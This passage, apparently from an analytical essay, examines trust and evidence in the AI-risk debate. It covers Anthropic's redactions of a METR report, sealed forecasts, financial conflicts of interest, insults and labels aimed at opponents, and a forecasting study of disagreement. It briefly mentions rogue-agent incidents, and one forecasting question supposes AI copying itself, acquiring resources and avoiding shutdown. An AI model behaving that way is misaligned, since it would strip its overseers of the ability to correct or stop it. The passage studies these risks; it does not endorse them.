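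Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

The danger of disclosing information can't justify these agreements, because they covered criticism of any kind. They also made former employees' silence misleading. Before the *Vox* report, a layperson could reasonably have taken that silence as a sign that the employees had few complaints.

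Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he wanted to be free to say, although it doesn't show that he was right.

### Redactions at Anthropic

The most important hidden evidence of 2026 is about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose estimate helped bring forward the AI Futures Project's dates in November, had interviewed staff and seen internal figures on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". One of the AI Futures forecasters also pointed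 out the redactions and called the public evidence on timelines inadequate.

METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure is much better than silent omission because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

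Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A skeptic like Klainerman, who thinks AI is far from improving itself without people, would want to see that analysis more than anything else in the report. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the investigation. He also endorsed Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

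Anthropic's omission of its uncertainty about how much AI speeds up its work is harder to excuse, because a competitor could hardly use that information to build a better model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, which is consistent with the public sentence. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

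*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. Anthropic seems to have been most secretive about how it does research, where secrecy also protects its lead over competitors.

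In September, Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

### Trusted readers, sealed forecasts and later release

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as the remedy for secrecy and conflicts of interest. The company argues it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the unpublished information and report their conclusions. It says evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially.

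A trusted reader is useful only if it is willing to disagree in public, as METR has done. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

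METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could lose both benefits by offending them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redactions were misleading. But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and said its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

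It would help if more people could read the full METR report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, requested it in November, but Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

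Byrne answered the same day. In his letter, also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That conclusion is hasty, because someone who fears a race has a safety reason not to help competitors. But his main point is sound, because the harm White describes would come from publication, and a confidential copy would avoid most of it, though the copy could leak.

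Some remedies don't require trusting a reader. A researcher can seal a prediction by publishing its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the code, and if the researcher adds random characters to the document before calculating the hash, nobody can recover the text by guessing. In 2018, MIRI could have sealed a page describing what its project should achieve by 2020, and released the page then.

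Sealing predictions works only if the researcher promises to open all of them. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so someone could seal all eight, open only the correct one and appear to have perfect foresight.

Hashes also make later release more credible. Anthropic could publish the hash of the unredacted METR report now and the report itself in two years, when it would be much less useful to competitors. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered it. The release would come too late to influence decisions made in 2027, but evaluators and companies would know that someone would eventually check.

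### LeCun and open publication

LeCun meets the marker for opening work to scrutiny and has one of the best records on openness in the comparison group. He founded a laboratory at Meta that published much of its research, and he has long defended the open release of models. During an argument with Elon Musk in May 2024, he cited more than 80 technical papers he had published since January 2022 and insisted that research must be published to count as science.

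Some of LeCun's reassurances, however, have depended on information that only his employer had. In 2019 he told Russell that Facebook had changed its objective, but outsiders couldn't check how well the change had worked. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the *Wall Street Journal* internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that a 2018 change to its ranking of posts was rewarding outrage. The documents are consistent with LeCun's statement that the objective had changed, but they show that the new objective also had a serious fault, which the public learned about through a leak.

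Open models have similar gaps, because a company can release a model's weights without its training data or a full account of its testing. After leaving Meta, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the company had fudged Llama 4's results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. He deserves credit for saying so, but people who relied on the published scores needed to know months earlier.

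### Salaries, shares and books

When someone hides their evidence, others have to take their word for it, so what they stand to gain matters more. Anderson counts a financial stake in a claim as a warning sign, and nearly everyone prominent in this dispute has one.

| Who | Financial interest | What it gives them a reason to say |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Salaries from MIRI, which depends on donors; a book | The danger is extreme |
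| Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil | Mechanize, which aims to automate most work | Faster automation is safe |
| LeCun | AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models | Language models are a dead end |
| Andreessen | His firm's investments in AI developers | Regulation should be light |
| Anthropic's leaders | Shares in the company | AI is powerful, and careful companies should build it |
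| Marcus | Books and a newsletter | The industry oversells AI |

In an online argument about the Mechanize founders' essay, a critic put Yudkowsky's salary at $600,000 a year and Soares's at $235,000. US charities must list their highest salaries in public tax filings, so readers can check such figures. MIRI has also depended heavily on a few donors. Of the roughly $6.4 million in support it listed in December 2020, $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy.

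Defenders replied that safety researchers at OpenAI start at $310,000 to $460,000, not counting shares, so the two men could probably earn as much elsewhere. Yudkowsky added that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also said he had changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when his main funder was paying him to build AI as fast as possible and he told the funder that it might be necessary to make AI safe first.

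Barnett conceded that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does. But he said he had formed them before he had any plan to start a company, and he pointed to hundreds of skeptical comments he had written since 2023. Another participant answered that people with a motive often deceive themselves first, so sincerity doesn't rule out bias.

Books are a smaller financial interest, and authors seldom disclose what they earn from them. If a book pays $3 a copy and sells 100,000 copies, two co-authors get $150,000 each. People on both sides have written books, including Russell, Mitchell, Pinker, and Narayanan and Kapoor, so this income doesn't favor either side. It probably encourages bold claims, since a book predicting certain death or exposing a fraud will usually outsell one expressing moderate concern.

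### What an interest shows

A financial interest makes a person's statements less informative. Suppose a commentator with no stake would call AI safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts with a 50% chance that AI is safe should move to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, after hearing the commentator call it safe. Suppose an investor would say the same thing 95% of the time if AI is safe and 70% of the time if it isn't. The same reader should move only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or 58%. The investor's reassurance should still make the reader slightly more confident that AI is safe, not less.

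A warning from the same investor would be much stronger evidence. The investor would give a warning 5% of the time if AI is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't, so the chance of danger rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86%.

It therefore matters whether an interest favors warning or reassurance, and for AI companies this is unclear. LeCun thinks their leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. If he is right, their warnings serve their own interests, as the investor's reassurance does. But warnings can also bring regulation and frighten customers. The most informative warnings are specific and harm the company's business, for example by delaying a release.

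Yudkowsky, Barnett and LeCun all held roughly their present views before they had their present financial interests, so money probably doesn't explain how they formed those views. It could still explain why they don't change their minds. A founder who decided that automation was dangerous would have to abandon a company, and MIRI might lose donors if Soares decided that the danger was small.

In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to a minister about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of a public research agency. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a "clear conflict of interest" but did not allege that he had acted improperly. She asked what safeguards existed and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular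 decisions.

A published argument needs much less protection of this kind. If Barnett's criticism of the evolution analogy is wrong, a critic can show where, regardless of what Barnett earns from Mechanize. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in this way.

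## Ridicule, labels and attacks on standing

A critic who can't check an opponent's evidence, or doesn't want to, can attack the opponent instead. People tend to treat all such attacks as bad manners, but they include three different acts:

- A rude answer is an insult added to an answer. The critic calls a forecast idiotic and explains which number in it is wrong.
- A bare insult takes the place of an answer. The critic calls the forecast idiotic and stops there.
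- A false description is an untrue statement about what an opponent believes or wants. The critic says, perhaps very politely, that the forecaster expects disaster by 2027, when the forecaster said 2040.

Readers can usually tell a rude answer from a mere insult by crossing out the insulting words and checking whether a reason remains that the opponent can reply to. If one does, the rudeness reveals little about the critic's epistemic responsibility.

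A bare insult contains no argument. A critic who had a clear occasion to respond to an argument but only insulted the person who made it comes close to dialogic irrationality. If the critic also expects people to take the verdict on trust, that is what Elizabeth Anderson calls arrogance.

False descriptions are the most serious of the three. Anderson counts persistently misrepresenting opponents, and falsely accusing them of dishonesty, as signs that a speaker is dishonest and not just careless. Persistence matters because anyone can misremember an opponent's view once.

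Anderson's first criterion is expertise, so it is fair to ask whether a speaker is in a position to know what they claim, and asking need not be an insult.

### Scientists on each other

Russell told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun was wrong about self-preservation, and added that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". This was rude, since Russell gave the coffee argument in the same passage. In the 2019 Facebook thread, LeCun complained that Russell had "called me stupid" in that interview. He pasted in the passage, which let readers check his complaint. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reprints it, and the word "stupid" isn't there. But Russell had clearly implied that LeCun was slow to understand, so LeCun was exaggerating a real insult.

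Russell was sarcastic in the thread too, joking that the National Rifle Association would approve of Zador's idea of protective robots. Bengio began his summary by writing that they were "making some progress towards a healthy debate". He treated the joke as an argument that defensive robots might have bad goals of their own and would already be armed. Stating the reason behind a taunt while ignoring the taunt is one way to moderate a heated exchange.

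In a later debate on LeCun's Facebook page, Bengio compared releasing powerful AI systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison and said that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe. VentureBeat called the debate "fiery", but its account of more than 150 comments includes no personal insult by either man.

LeCun was much harsher about Dario Amodei in October 2026. He told *Fortune* that Amodei was "completely deluded" and later called him "crazy" (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He had given reasons for not worrying about the year's rogue-agent incidents, so on that subject he was rude but did address the concern. He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and blamed "paranoia" among its followers for poor decisions inside AI labs. Paranoia might explain why some people fear AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong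 to fear it.

LeCun's most questionable remark was that Amodei tries to keep his distance from effective altruism but is "totally into it". Amodei has denied being an adherent. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist causes. Amodei has also attended the movement's events and sympathized with some of its ideas. These facts are reasonable evidence that he sympathizes with the movement, but his brother-in-law's career doesn't show that he is hiding his beliefs. For this remark, LeCun gets a rating of "not met" on describing opponents fairly.

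Yudkowsky has attacked the competence of people on his own side as well as skeptics. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that the field of AI safety was not being "remotely productive" on its deadliest problems. He took it as a bad sign that after two decades he was still the one writing a list of them. Christiano replied that the list was mostly useful as rhetoric or teaching, so other researchers' failure to write one showed little about their ability. Yudkowsky's remark was rude, and although he gave dozens of arguments alongside it, it also encouraged readers to discount any expert who disagreed with him.

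### "Doomer", "cult" and "theology"

Accelerationists use "doomer" as an insult, along with "decel", short for "decelerationist", though some risk proponents call themselves doomers. The main problem with the word is that it covers both Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. A critic who refutes Yudkowsky's view can therefore seem to have refuted the more moderate view as well.

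Labels often come with an argument. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews Kaplan about what the rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show and where he thinks the real risks are. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He also addresses the AI companies' reply that their models will work out the missing steps by programming better versions of themselves. Proponents can dispute each of these points, but they would have nothing specific to dispute if Newport had only used the words "fairy tale".

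"Cult" is a stronger charge, because it implies that people hold a belief out of loyalty or fear. Christiano has disagreed openly with Yudkowsky, which would be unusual in a cult, but newcomers have also kept silent because they feared for their reputations, which would be less surprising in one. Andreessen used the word in 2023 without discussing either kind of evidence. His use of it was largely an unsupported insult, since he had spent most of his discussion of extinction describing his opponents' motives.

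Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize at least had a reason for comparing Yudkowsky and Soares's work to theology, since they were complaining that nobody can test it yet. But the word "theology" only adds a comparison with religious leaders, which they had themselves called unfair. According to Marcus, the *New York Times* reviewer went further and likened the book to Scientology. Marcus says his own review was kinder and took the details more seriously.

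Proponents also use ridicule. In one online argument about whether they make testable claims, a defender posted a meme that compared AI to a fire in a room with a dog. A critic who had often seen the meme on Twitter objected that it mocked people for wanting predictions. The defender replied that someone who says the fire will kill the dog also predicts that the flames will spread and the room will get hotter. Those predictions count against anyone who expected the fire to go out, but not against someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive.

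This is a serious point about testing theories, because a prediction's usefulness depends on which rival theory it is meant to rule out. It also concedes that the predictions don't test the views of skeptics who expect very capable AI, such as the Mechanize founders. People who see only the meme see the mockery but not the explanation or the concession.

### The TESCREAL label

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a future in which technology transforms humanity, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the people who might live in it. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements overlap and share origins, and that supporters use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive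 or harmful projects.

The label is defensible as history, because many of the connections are real and readers can check them. Yudkowsky, for example, helped to found the modern rationalist movement, and in 2001 he was still being paid to build AI as fast as possible. Effective altruists have funded much of the research on AI risk, including his. Someone who reads only the technical arguments would miss this history.

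But people with a common background can want opposite things. Critics can apply the label to both Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on building superintelligence, and Verdon, who wants to speed AI up. It fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, because progress in their own field alarmed them. The history of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. Russell's coffee robot has the same reason to disable the human regardless of who first thought of the example.

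Saying that a movement uses fear to justify its projects is also a claim about people's motives. A historian can support it with letters, budgets and speeches. Anyone who applies it to a particular person needs evidence about that person, because without it the label can easily be false.

### The attacks on Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a thread of seven posts. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Five days later, paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation thread by Jan Leike of OpenAI.

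His thread raised two questions that need different evidence. Coxon could know what people at the companies believe after three years of working there. But his job matters much less than his arguments in judging whether those people are right.

A colleague quickly supported him on the first. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". paddo's summary changed this to "this decade", which shortens ten years to about four. The blogger was sympathetic to Coxon, so false descriptions come from sympathizers as well as opponents.

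Hubinger's reply also weakens the common accusation that AI companies only pretend to fear extinction to advertise their products. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that private conversations and old statements suggest the founders' fears are real. It adds that the industry opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if companies had invented the danger to attract regulation. LeCun's two criticisms of Amodei are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have an interest in making AI look powerful, but if he is "deluded", he believes his own warnings.

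Marcus began his response to Coxon by defending him, writing that people, apparently on the political right, were "trying to assassinate Coxon's character". He listed false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and a description of him as an entry-level employee, although Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He then explained why he rejected the forecast, and said he was only presuming that Coxon relied on an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Marcus's description of Coxon meets the marker for describing opponents fairly.

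Marcus was less fair to "Doomers" in general. He wrote that they seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", and that investors "toss in billions more" whenever Doomers warn of extinction. He accompanied the first remark with a reasonable challenge to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person and not just a great many. The second remark is a causal claim, and he gave no evidence for it. Swoboda and colleagues found that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply.

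The most detailed attack came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argued that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became alarmed by his work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a foundation that funds much of effective altruism, although Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip".

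If this history is right, the researcher feared AI before he joined the lab, not because of what he saw there, so his resignation is weaker evidence that the inside of a lab is alarming. This history does not affect his testimony about his colleagues, which Hubinger confirmed.

The rest of Goertzel's case is weaker. He mentions that the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried came from the same movement, then says it would be unfair to blame the whole movement for him. He also suspects a plan, because an effective altruist charity advises people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. But someone who sincerely wanted to reduce the danger might do the same. Goertzel himself says Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt" and praises his technical ability.

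Money is an unlikely motive for Jacob Coxon's warning. He told Axios that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested, so he would gain nothing if the warning raised the company's value. Pearl (2026) reported this under a mocking headline, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

A later accusation concerned Coxon's honesty. On September 24 the media company Pirate Wires said that a public relations firm, DEY., had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organization. The post relied on unnamed sources. SmokingJoe (2026) copied it to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. On September 25, Smith (2026) treated the accusation as settled in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

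That evidence does not show whether Coxon told the truth when he denied having help. The denial was false if the firm was already working for him, which would count against his honesty, but true if he hired it afterward. Dated emails or a contract could show when he hired the firm, though the answer would not change the probability of extinction.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon without attacking him. Forlini complained that Coxon had not explained what people should do about the danger, a complaint Coxon could answer by proposing something.

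### How insults affect trust

Experiments suggest that aggression somewhat reduces trust in a speaker. König and Jucks, in *Hot topics in science communication* (2019), showed people online one of four versions of a scientific debate. One debater spoke either neutrally or aggressively, and the researchers introduced him as either a scientist or a lobbyist. Viewers found the aggressive debater less trustworthy and his information less credible. They also trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but found his information just as credible.

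Insults from bystanders can instead polarize readers. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Ashley Anderson and colleagues gave 1,183 Americans the same balanced blog post about nanosilver, a material made of tiny silver particles, with either civil or rude comments below it. The rude comments pushed the technology's supporters and opponents further apart in how risky they thought it was, rather than making everybody more worried. If rude comments about AI have the same effect, a reader who follows the dispute through angry comment threads may become more certain without learning anything.

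Neither experiment was about AI or tested whether rude speakers are wrong more often. People may therefore distrust a correct speaker for being aggressive, and may miss a false description if it is polite.

### Setting, fame and side

People on both sides have been rude, and the same person can behave very differently from one setting to another.

| Speaker | Target | Setting | Could the target reply on the spot? | Act |
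|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | LeCun | Magazine interview | No | Rude answer |
| Russell | Zador | Comment thread | Yes | Rude answer |
| LeCun | Bengio | Comment thread | Yes | No insult reported |
| LeCun | Amodei | Magazine interview | No | Rude answer and an unproven claim about his beliefs |
| Yudkowsky | AI safety researchers | Online essay | No | Rude answer |
| Andreessen | Risk proponents | Online essay | No | Largely a bare insult |
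| Mechanize founders | Yudkowsky and Soares | Online essay | No | Rude answer |

In these seven cases, speakers who faced their targets always gave an argument. The two worst attacks, Andreessen's "cult" and LeCun's claim about Amodei, were aimed at people who weren't present. This makes sense, because someone who misdescribes Bengio in a thread he is part of can expect a quick correction. But seven chosen examples can't prove the pattern, and journalists exaggerate it by printing the sharpest lines from long interviews.

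Fame explains less about tone. Bengio and LeCun are about equally well known, but Bengio calmed the 2019 thread, while LeCun's tone ranges from patient to scornful. Fame is a better guide to who gets attacked. Coxon was almost unknown on September 8. He had a Wikipedia article the next day, and by September 10 Marcus was already correcting false stories about him.

A fairer test would use equal numbers of interviews, essays and direct replies from each member of the comparison group, remove the names, and have readers from both sides sort the insults. If the setting matters most, Russell's interviews should look more like LeCun's interviews than like his direct replies.

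## Surveys and organized debates between the two sides

People argue differently in an interview than in a direct exchange, so it is fairest to compare the two sides in the same setting. Researchers have tried this with a two-month joint project and a survey, and event organizers have tried it with a debate on stage.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 forecasting tournament, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024, and the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

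Eleven of the participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. In the tournament, each had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this group. The organizers looked for people who explained their reasons clearly and would cooperate, so the participants were probably more patient than most people who argue about AI. "Skeptic" is a relative label, since one of the skeptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

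The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Both groups then spent eight weeks explaining their forecasts on a private forum and replying to each other. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The callers had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when a discussion turned combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33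 questions and spent about an hour on each of four others.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, with the concerned group's odds of catastrophe going from about 333 times the skeptics' odds to about 208 times. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the other side as a group.

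Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. One decided that some of the probability belonged to an AI takeover that fell short of the study's definition, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

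### Whether they understood each other

Critics of the earlier tournament suggested that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for concern. To check this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's account of its own arguments with its opponents' account of them.

The two groups produced similar lists. Both reported that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also reported that concerned people think alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that progress is fast, and that competition makes developers careless. One skeptic imitated the other side's irritation by complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Most of these participants came close to stating the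 opposing view well enough to pass for one of its supporters, which Christiano had doubted Yudkowsky could do.

Skeptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, and that nobody has enough evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case lists neither point separately. Rosenberg and colleagues count the arrival date of far-superhuman AI and the likelihood of dangerous goals among the main causes of the disagreement, so the summary was weakest on two of the points that mattered most. The skeptics also misjudged part of the concerned group's case. They often named caution about an unlikely disaster as one of the best arguments for concern, but the concerned participants seldom did, because most of them didn't think the disaster was unlikely.

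### The best cruxes

The table lists some of the questions participants considered, all with a 2030 deadline. The figures are group medians, so those in the same row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Question | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
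| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Careful thinkers mostly agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
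| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

The METR question would narrow the disagreement between the groups the most. If METR found these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If it found none by 2030, the concerned group would become slightly less concerned. But for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or 5%.

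Most of the answers that would change one group's estimate would hardly change the other's. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry, while the skeptics, who had little faith in theory, would not change their estimate. The skeptics wanted to know about demonstrated harm, such as an AI swinging an election on its own or developers having to shut one down for seeking power.

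Several popular subjects were nearly useless as cruxes. Neither faster US economic growth before 2030 nor a law requiring developers to test AI before release would change the median member's view in either group. The mathematics question also had little effect. AI has since solved some famous open problems, but by the participants' own account, this should not have moved either side much.

### Stubbornness or different starting points

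The small shifts that look like obstinacy are partly a result of extreme starting estimates, which people must expect to change very little if they are consistent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

People who respond to evidence in the same way can still disagree widely. Suppose both groups learn a fact that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% should move to 40%, and a skeptic at 0.1% should move to 0.2%. Both have doubled their odds, but the gap between them has grown in percentage points.

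The two sides had different starting points, which had little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

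Much of the disagreement was about timing, and a question that ends in 2100 leaves out most of what the skeptics are worried about. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the question about AI risk to the next thousand years and included disasters such as the loss of half the population, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics.

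There is still some reason to expect more movement than the study found. When a careful person sees the same evidence and reaches a very different estimate, that disagreement is itself evidence, so people who considered each other equally reliable would have moved well toward the middle. These participants evidently did not see each other that way. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Superforecasters changing their minds would affect the concerned group somewhat, but alignment researchers changing theirs would not affect the median skeptic at all.

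Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect a judgment about who is reliable than loyalty, because when someone whose reasoning people trust changes their mind, it suggests that new information has appeared. Each side also has a reason to discount the other. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next two years.

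Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely change sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory had become more precise.

On balance, different starting assumptions explain the result better than stubbornness does. Stubborn people don't usually spend 80 hours on the other side's case, summarize it well and then name the events that would change their minds. If METR later reports the abilities described in the table and the skeptics remain at 0.1%, that will be good evidence of stubbornness.

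The design tested the skeptics' openness better than the concerned group's. Only the skeptics got a reading list, and the organizers arranged three question-and-answer sessions for them with experts on AI risk. The concerned participants got no comparable introduction to the skeptics' arguments. Some of them may have been familiar with those arguments for years, but equal treatment would have required assigning them reading too.

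### What AI experts know about the other side's ideas

Field surveyed a broader group, emailing 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. About 10% responded, for a total of 111 participants. Roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. People with strong feelings about AI safety, for or against, may have been more likely to respond.

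Field's survey compares academics with very few safety researchers. All nine of the safety researchers' average scores in the table of opinions are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places (such as 1.86 and 4.29), which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship program that also funded the survey, as Field discloses.

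The paper's abstract doesn't match its table because of how the abstract is worded. The 21% it describes as having "heard of" instrumental convergence chose one of the top two of five familiarity levels, meaning they knew the idea well or fairly well. In the table, 63% chose one of the bottom two levels, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure must be higher because the 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

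In the same survey, 51% of experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% of the experts seem to have accepted something close to its conclusion while knowing at most its name.

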